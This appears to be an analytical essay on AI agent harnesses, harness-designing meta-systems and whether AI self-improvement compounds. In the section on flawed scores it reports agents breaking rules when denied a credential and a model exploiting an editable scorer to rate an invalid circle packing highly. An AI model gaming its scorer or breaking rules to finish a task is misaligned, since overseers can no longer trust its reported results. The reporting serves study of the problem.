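With lower-tier models, the developers' own harnesses led again, by 5 to 7 points according to *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026). *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) did not find this reversal in a small test with Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 16 out of 16 with a minimal harness and 14 out of 16 with a prescriptive one. But the eight jobs were easy, and one was there to expose a short time limit.

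A harness can also require better judgement than a weak model has. *Harness-Zero* describes an alternative to fixed code, in which a second copy of the model reviews each step and may replace it. With guidance developed through a search, this approach scored 57 percent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about the same as the Meta-Harness design's 58 percent. On the weaker Qwen model, it scored 36 percent to Meta-Harness's 48 percent, because the reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps it examined and did more harm than good. A harness that relies on the model's judgement can therefore become more useful as models improve.

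Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with general-purpose harnesses, but not with one that a meta-system had fitted to one kind of task, so their results don't show that such searches have become pointless. A search might even produce something similar to Freehand. The best harness from the Meta-Harness search on terminal tasks left the agent's behaviour alone and just gave it information about what was on the computer.

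### Do stronger models depend less on their harness?

If the argument in *Freehand* is right, strong models should lose less performance than weak ones when moved from their developer's harness to a plain one. Ramp, a financial software company, ran coding models with both kinds of harness. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared how much performance each of 13 models lost with its score on a general intelligence index.

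The stronger models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak. Strength accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in losses, and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about one time in 20. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points in the plain harness and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8.

A ceiling on the score doesn't explain these differences. In their own harnesses, Terra solved 70.4 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.4 percent, so their scores had similar room to rise or fall, but Fable's fell by only 0.4 points.

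Other comparisons found little average difference between elaborate and simple harnesses. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study that ran five models on nearly 500 software tasks with three harnesses. The most elaborate and the most minimal harnesses had success rates equivalent to within 5 percentage points, though the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed which problems an agent solved about as often as rerunning the same setup did. The cost per task varied by up to a factor of three.

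An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks. It solved 48.8 percent with Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent with a neutral one. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on repairs to existing software but almost 24 ahead on contest problems. There were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds up, the best harness for a model depends on the task, which would support designing harnesses for particular tasks.

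### A 30-point gap on the newest puzzles

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that harnesses still matter for frontier models. The benchmark puts an agent in a series of small games without explaining the rules or the goal, so it must learn both by playing. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 with a "provider adapter", a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

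Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap in September. It scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness, but that run used a different reasoning setting. At the same setting, Astra scored 98.6 percent with the adapted harness, according to Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026), and the run cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the standard harness. So the gain didn't come from spending more, whereas some of Poetiq's gain on ARC-AGI-2 may have.

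An earlier experiment suggests that the standard harness did too little to preserve the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two settings together tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played. The other turned on compaction, which condenses the history when it grows too long. An agent that works out a game's hidden rule and then loses its reasoning may have to work out the rule again.

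This large harness effect is compatible with *Freehand* because OpenAI's two settings help the model remember what it has already worked out, without giving it advice about how to play. Memory mattered less in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because terminal and office tasks leave much of the progress in files the agent can reread.

Stronger models therefore seem to need fewer instructions about how to work, but they still need memory, tools and enough time. Meta-systems can search for better instructions or for better ways to provide these resources. On this evidence, a harness that improves a model's memory and access to information is more likely to help that model's successor than one that prescribes a procedure.

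### One harness for every model

Even among models of the same period, the best harness for one is often not the best for another. Runta, a company that sells computing environments for agents, tested 22 harness configurations with each of five models, running every pair four times on each of 62 terminal tasks. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* names a different best-value harness for each model, based on cost and pass rate. Codex had the lowest cost per task with GLM-5.3 but ranked 16th with Kimi K3.

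Four of the five winners are uncertain. Runta repeatedly redrew the set of tasks at random to see how often each winner stayed first. Codex stayed first for GLM-5.3 in 99.6 percent of the draws, but the other four winners stayed first for their models in only 25 to 53 percent. The changes in rank between models are better evidence than the names of the winners. The typical harness moved 11 places out of 22 in the cost ranking from one model to another.

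Runta also broke down the variation in cost by source. The choice of model accounted for 92.8 percent, largely because list prices differ by a factor of 20 or more. The harness alone accounted for 2.3 percent, and the pairing of model and harness accounted for the remaining 4.9 percent, so the pairing mattered about twice as much as any general advantage of one harness over another.

These were all general-purpose harnesses with default settings, and a company that sells environments for running agents has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the results are a reason to retest a harness whenever the model changes. Retesting makes a harness more work to maintain, but a meta-system can automate it.

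### When a harness keeps growing

Designers often improve a harness by adding to it, but additions can interfere with things that already work. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil et al., 2026) measures this interference with 802 tasks. An agent starts with the tools the tasks need most often, and the experimenters add rarer ones over three to six stages. At every stage, a fresh agent repeats the earlier tasks. The tools for those tasks are still available and the model hasn't changed, so a lower score suggests that the larger harness is the cause.

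Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 12.1 percent with added tools, 13.8 percent with added skills (written procedures), and 46.4 percent with added specialist agents. In the specialist-agent version, a lead agent has no tools of its own and must choose and coordinate the right specialists, so each new specialist adds another way for delegation to fail. The project page, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, reports a smaller worst loss, 34.7 percent, also with specialist agents.

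Learning from experience did not reliably help. An agent with fifty tools may choose the wrong one if it relies on notes it made when it had ten. Ke and colleagues found that the methods that best protected old abilities could make it harder to learn to use new tools, and vice versa.

Unlike these agents, a meta-system can reject an addition that lowers the score on old tasks. This works only if the old tasks stay in the search set, so each evaluation takes more compute as the harness takes on more kinds of work. A designer that searches only on the newest task could make the harness worse at earlier ones without any sign of it in the score.

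### How long a lead lasts

Poetiq's harness set a record of 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro matched that score within weeks without the harness. Eleven months after the record, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, as Mowshowitz also reports.

This doesn't show that Poetiq's harness stopped working, because scores on the benchmark have little room left to rise. The harness removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. If it removed the same share of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, the score would rise by only 1.4 points, or fewer than two puzzles in 120.

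Cost gives another way to measure a lead, because it can keep falling after scores reach their ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a harness makes a given score a times cheaper, newer models will match that saving without it after t years:

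t = ln(a) / ln(13)

A harness that halves the cost saves as much as a little over three months of this trend. The saving in Jain's experiment, from $0.41 to $0.27, equals about eight weeks of it. At the same rate, a score that cost Poetiq about $30 per puzzle in December 2025 would cost a little over $2 per puzzle in December 2026.

The 13-fold figure is an average, and individual tests can differ greatly from it. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a difficult science test fell by a factor of about 750 in under 18 months. The formula also assumes that the harness stays on its old model. If the harness also halves the cost on every new model, its owner stays three months ahead for as long as that continues. If it helps only the model it was designed for, the owner has about three months to recover the cost of the search.

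### What happens to the methods

A harness can also lose its lead when AI companies build its methods into the services they sell. ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that general improvements of this kind would move "behind the API" in this way, but that the best results on particular tasks would still depend on specialised knowledge and checkers supplied from outside. OpenAI's two settings fit the first part of the prediction, since its service now handles memory that a developer might otherwise have to manage.

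Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, carried a stronger version of the argument, in which models absorb parts of the harness into their weights, engineers then delete the parts they no longer need, and the remaining software helps people direct and check the model.

Two training experiments suggest that this can happen. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a method for training a model by reinforcement learning while it works inside an existing harness. One model gained 22.6 points when it trained in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness made by its developer, probably because it had already learned to work well there.

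*Harness-Zero* tests absorption more directly by training a model to behave as it would with the harness, the software that guides it, and then removing the harness. The model's score without the harness rose from 23.3 to 44.3 percent, slightly above the 41.7 percent with it, so at least in this case the model no longer needed the harness.

When a model learns to do what its harness did, the harness becomes unnecessary but the improvement remains. A meta-system could then contribute to later models by finding good methods for them to learn. But this requires retraining, the slow and expensive step that Poetiq's approach is meant to avoid, and the company that trains the model would decide which methods to keep.

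## Whether gains compound or level off

A model that has absorbed a good harness may also be a better designer, and a better designer may find better harnesses for the next model to absorb. People who expect meta-systems to speed up AI progress usually have some loop like this in mind. Their argument for acceleration needs four premises:

1. Designers produce better agents.
2. Designing is a skill that designers can improve in themselves.
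3. Each improvement helps the next round by enough to offset the harder problems that remain.
4. Nothing outside the loop sets a limit.

Designers can clearly produce better agents. Lu and colleagues found that these agents rarely match the harnesses engineers have built, but the argument only requires designers to improve on the agents they start with. There is also good evidence that designers can get better at designing. In *Hyperagents*, late designers improved the same starting agent far more than the original designer did, though the original designer was very basic.

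These two premises could both be true without any acceleration, because the remaining faults may get harder to fix faster than the designer improves.

### How much each gain helps the next

A simple model shows what it would take to offset the harder problems. Let A(t) be the designer's ability after t rounds of improving itself:

A(t+1) = A(t) + k·A(t)^φ

The number k sets the size of the first gain. The exponent φ (phi) combines two opposing effects. A better designer finds improvements more easily, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. If these effects cancel out, φ is 0 and every round adds the same amount. Gains grow from round to round if φ is positive and shrink if it is negative.

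The table shows five cases in which ability starts at 1 and the first round adds 0.10:

| φ | Ability after 10 rounds | Ability after 20 rounds | Gain in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 53 | 19.5 |

When φ is between 0 and 1, gains grow more slowly than ability. At 0.5, the first round adds 10 percent and the twentieth adds about 5 percent. At exactly 1, every round adds the same percentage, so growth is exponential. Above 1, the percentage rises each round, reaching 58 percent by round 20 when φ is 1.5. If that designer improved continuously instead of in rounds, its ability would become infinite at time 20 according to the equation. That is physically impossible, so some limit missing from the equation would have to stop the growth first.

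Gains can therefore compound without an explosion. Later gains are larger whenever φ is above 0, but growth is faster than exponential only when φ is above 1. The table also shows why it is hard to estimate φ from short experiments. After ten rounds, ability is 2.2 if φ is 0.5 and 2.6 if φ is 1, and random variation between runs could easily hide that difference.

The value of φ also depends on the unit of measurement. If a designer's ability doubles every round, its logarithm rises by the same amount every round, so the same growth is exponential on one scale and linear on the other. One sensible unit is the compute a designer needs to achieve a fixed gain from a fixed starting point, because halving the compute needed means the same thing in any round.

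Hardly any experiments follow a designer's ability over several rounds. *RSIFlow* comes closest, with five versions of one designer. Measured by each version's gain from a common start, the designer's ability barely changed in the first round of self-editing, rose by 7 points in the second, and then rose by 2 and 1.5. Improvement seems to slow after the second round, but each gain comes from a single score. Experience doesn't automatically help a designer, and El, Yuksekgonul and Zou found that theirs did no better when it saw its earlier agents.

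### A ceiling the designer can't move

The growth equation has no upper limit, but a harness can only get so much out of a frozen model. Let C be the highest score that any harness could reach with that model on a given task, and let r be the share of the remaining gap that the designer closes in each round:

S(t+1) = S(t) + r·(C − S(t))

If the score S starts at 0.20, the ceiling is 0.60 and the designer closes 20 percent of the remaining gap each round, the next three scores are 0.28, 0.344 and 0.395. A designer twice as efficient closes 40 percent each round and reaches 0.36, 0.456 and 0.514. It comes within 0.01 of the ceiling after 8 rounds instead of 17, but neither designer can exceed 0.60.

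Suppose the designer also improves, so that r starts at 5 percent and doubles every round. The gains in the first five rounds are 2.0, 3.8, 6.8, 10.9 and 13.1 points, which looks like the start of an explosion. In the sixth round the gain is at most 3.3 points, because only that much of the gap is left. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* says that, in practice, accelerating growth is always part of an S-curve, which later slows and stops. The important question is how much progress happens before the slowdown.

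So a designer may still be improving when its benchmark score levels off. In the example, the designer is better in the sixth round than in any earlier round, but it gains only a quarter of what it gained in the fifth. The score could also level off because the last unsolved questions have wrong answer keys or are far harder than the rest. Putting a stronger model in the same harness would help separate these explanations, since the score should start rising again if the old model was the limit.

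Nobody knows the ceiling C for a real model and task, and it can be far above the model's score in a plain harness. For example, changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Scores in a run can also level off well below C because the designer keeps trying the same kind of change.

### Training the model along with its harness

The obvious way to raise the limit on gains is to train the model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called HASE that changes the model's weights, the harness and the task solutions together. One small model, Qwen3-8B, both solves the tasks and designs the harness. In each attempt, it can submit a solution straight away or first read and edit files such as its prompt, its memory or the script that looks up examples.

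The model is rewarded for the quality of the solution it produces with the edited harness, not for the edit itself. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, then adjusts the model's weights. At first, an edit applies only to the attempt in which the model made it. At the end of each phase, a fixed program tests the most promising edits and makes the best one permanent, so the model trains in the new harness during the next phase.

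One test was the disease-diagnosis task from the Meta-Harness experiments. The trained 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times its size and used a harness that Claude Code had designed. HASE needed no outside designer, but its model was also trained on the task, so the result doesn't show that Qwen designs harnesses as well as Claude Code does.

The Heilbronn problem is a more direct test of the ceiling. The task is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The score levelled off when Luo and colleagues froze the model's weights, but kept improving when they let the weights change. This is what we would expect if the frozen model had been the limit, but it is only one geometry problem, and freezing the weights also removed the system's main way of learning from its attempts.

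HASE changes its own designer, because the model being trained also edits the harness. Luo and colleagues did not test whether a late version of the model edits harnesses better than an early one when both start from the same point. The experiment therefore shows a higher performance ceiling but not whether improvement compounds. The method also requires retraining. In the Heilbronn experiment, each phase used 1,024 attempts and a round of reinforcement learning on a computing cluster.

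### The cost of finding out what works

Even if gains show no sign of leveling off, a loop can run only as fast as it can test its changes. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks for 80 rounds, or roughly four hours per round. If testing took three of those hours, the loop would be only a third faster even if designing each change took no time.

Smaller gains also take more testing to detect. Suppose two harnesses solve about half of all tasks, and each attempts its own random set. For a difference of 4 points to be twice the typical random error, each harness needs about 1,250 tasks. For 2 points it needs 5,000, and for 1 point 20,000. Giving both harnesses the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. In the earlier example, where a designer closes 20 percent of the gap each round, the gain halves about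 every three rounds, so reliable testing would need about four times as many tasks every three rounds.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces testing by concentrating it on promising candidates, but human researchers devised that procedure. If a meta-system found more efficient ways to test its own designs, it would be easing the limit that testing places on its improvement. That would be better evidence that gains compound than another rise in a benchmark score.

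### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A better designer is also better at finding flaws in the scoring used to judge it, so a flaw that did no harm early in a run can dominate the results later. Self-improving agents cheat when the pressure is high enough. In trials where Lu and colleagues withheld the credential an agent needed to call its model, seven of eight runs broke the rules.

Luo and colleagues gave HASE a flawed scorer to test whether it could fix the flaw. The task was to pack circles into a square. The scorer, which the model could edit, checked that the numbers were valid but not whether circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model exploited this and scored 35.46 for a packing that a second scorer, which it couldn't edit, rated at zero.

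HASE rewarded changes to the faulty scorer only when they brought its results closer to those of the uneditable scorer. The first repair added the missing checks, and both scorers then gave a packing a score of 2.607. The model later found that the repaired scorer still missed very small overlaps because its tolerance was 10,000 times too large. After a second repair, the search reached 2.636, matching the best result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system.

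The repairs worked because the model couldn't edit the final standard. They fixed only the flaws that the model had already exploited, and Luo and colleagues note that agreement so far doesn't guarantee that the scorer will be correct in future. An exact final standard is easy to write for a packing problem, but nobody has one for choosing a research question or designing an experiment.

In a study Salvaggio describes, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't make good use of feedback or change course when an approach had clearly failed. A meta-system might improve agents at this kind of work too, but it would need a way to recognise better research, and expert judgement is slow and expensive to collect.

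### Who expects compounding, and why

Hao Wu and colleagues compared the published systems in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, and concluded that the systems do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". They identify three central constraints: feedback quality, interaction between updates, and independent validation. Interaction is a bigger problem when several parts change at once. In HASE, for instance, a prompt that suited the model's old weights may not suit the new ones.

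*Hyperagents* is more hopeful, and suggests that its runs may have levelled off because the tasks and scoring were fixed. If so, a designer that kept meeting new tasks might keep improving. That is plausible, because a tool for recording results is useful on almost any task. But a designer needs to invent such a tool only once, so early self-edits may be worth much more than later ones.

Poetiq's case depends more on speed. The company says its meta-system produced the ARC agents within hours, whereas a new model takes months to train. A loop that takes three hours per round could run nearly 3,000 rounds in a year, so even small gains would add up if they kept coming. If the underlying model is frozen, though, faster rounds only make the system reach its limit sooner. Poetiq can switch to a new model when one appears, but then the pace of long-term progress depends partly on the company that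 trained it.

The evidence so far suggests that gains from improving the harness around a frozen model level off. In the published runs long enough to show a trend, scores flattened within a few hundred rounds at most, and experienced designers mainly reached a similar score sooner. The experiments were small and many used weak models, so they provide little evidence about what a much stronger designer could do over a much longer run.

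### Laboratories run a wider loop

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that help to train their successors. At a laboratory, that loop includes researchers, training data, chips and new model weights as well as harnesses, so it isn't limited by a frozen model. It could accelerate without any change in harnesses, and training runs or chips could hold it back even if gains in harness design compounded. Evidence from laboratories is therefore relevant to whether AI can speed up AI progress, but it doesn't test Poetiq's claim that improving harnesses is a faster route than retraining.

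METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

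The interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

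The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change in pace is more likely than a single jump.

Gains compound only if the pace of improvement keeps rising. If a laboratory gained 10 points a year on the index and now gains 19, compounding would mean that it goes on to gain more than 19. A year of data is too short to show that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR had examined, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on whether the acceleration can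 continue.

The change itself is more certain than how much of it came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR's figure of 80 percent for AI's share is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

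### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of these two factors. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double.

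Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra computing for experiments, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. The requirement is lower if algorithms already supplied most of the earlier growth. The table extends the calculation to a pace four times the original:

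| Algorithms' share of earlier growth | Speed-up in algorithms for twice the pace | Labour for twice the pace | Labour for four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times | 9 times | 49 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 times | about 6 times | about 30 times |
| Four-fifths | 2.25 times | about 5 times | about 23 times |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence on that share in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. This points towards the lower rows of the table and fits METR's conclusion that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. However, Kaplan's account doesn't show how much of the algorithmic progress was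 due to AI.

Cotra's own estimate is that doubling the pace of progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. This is the same problem of remaining improvements being harder, on the scale of a whole company. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. Brinsa objects that people can feel 12 times more productive and still have to wait for a training run. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

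Code output is a more objective measure, but not a much better one. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic and concluded that, in every economic model tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

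On Cotra's measure, a steady pace is exponential growth, and doubling the pace once gives a faster exponential. In the growth model, that doubling changes only k, and φ stays at 1. Growth faster than exponential would require the pace to keep rising. Cotra thinks a continuing rise is a reasonable default expectation, because each better model would speed up the researchers further. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

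The table suggests why that might not happen so quickly. Going from twice to four times the original pace takes another increase in labour of about five times. AI labour can grow that fast, unlike human labour, because a company can run more copies of a model, but the copies and their experiments need chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Forethought expects both months-long training runs and a fixed supply of compute for experiments to slow progress. But it thinks better algorithms could shorten experiments and training runs, so neither obstacle would necessarily stop the acceleration.

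### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for the work that goes into progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

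A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, shows that the automation is uneven. In October, agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That average covers a wide range. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the work on inference code, the software that runs finished models.

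Agents can have a high success rate on some tasks and still speed up research only a little. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. For research to go four times as fast, agents would have to do three-quarters of the work instantly, including some tasks they now do badly. Their success rate is rising quickly, so the bottleneck may move, but OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

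By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and investment.

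At the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The October report is stronger evidence about pace because it includes a measurement, but the interview is more recent, and the pace may have changed since October. Both accounts could be right, because if the remaining problems are getting harder, AI could be doing a large share of the work and still only be keeping progress from slowing down.
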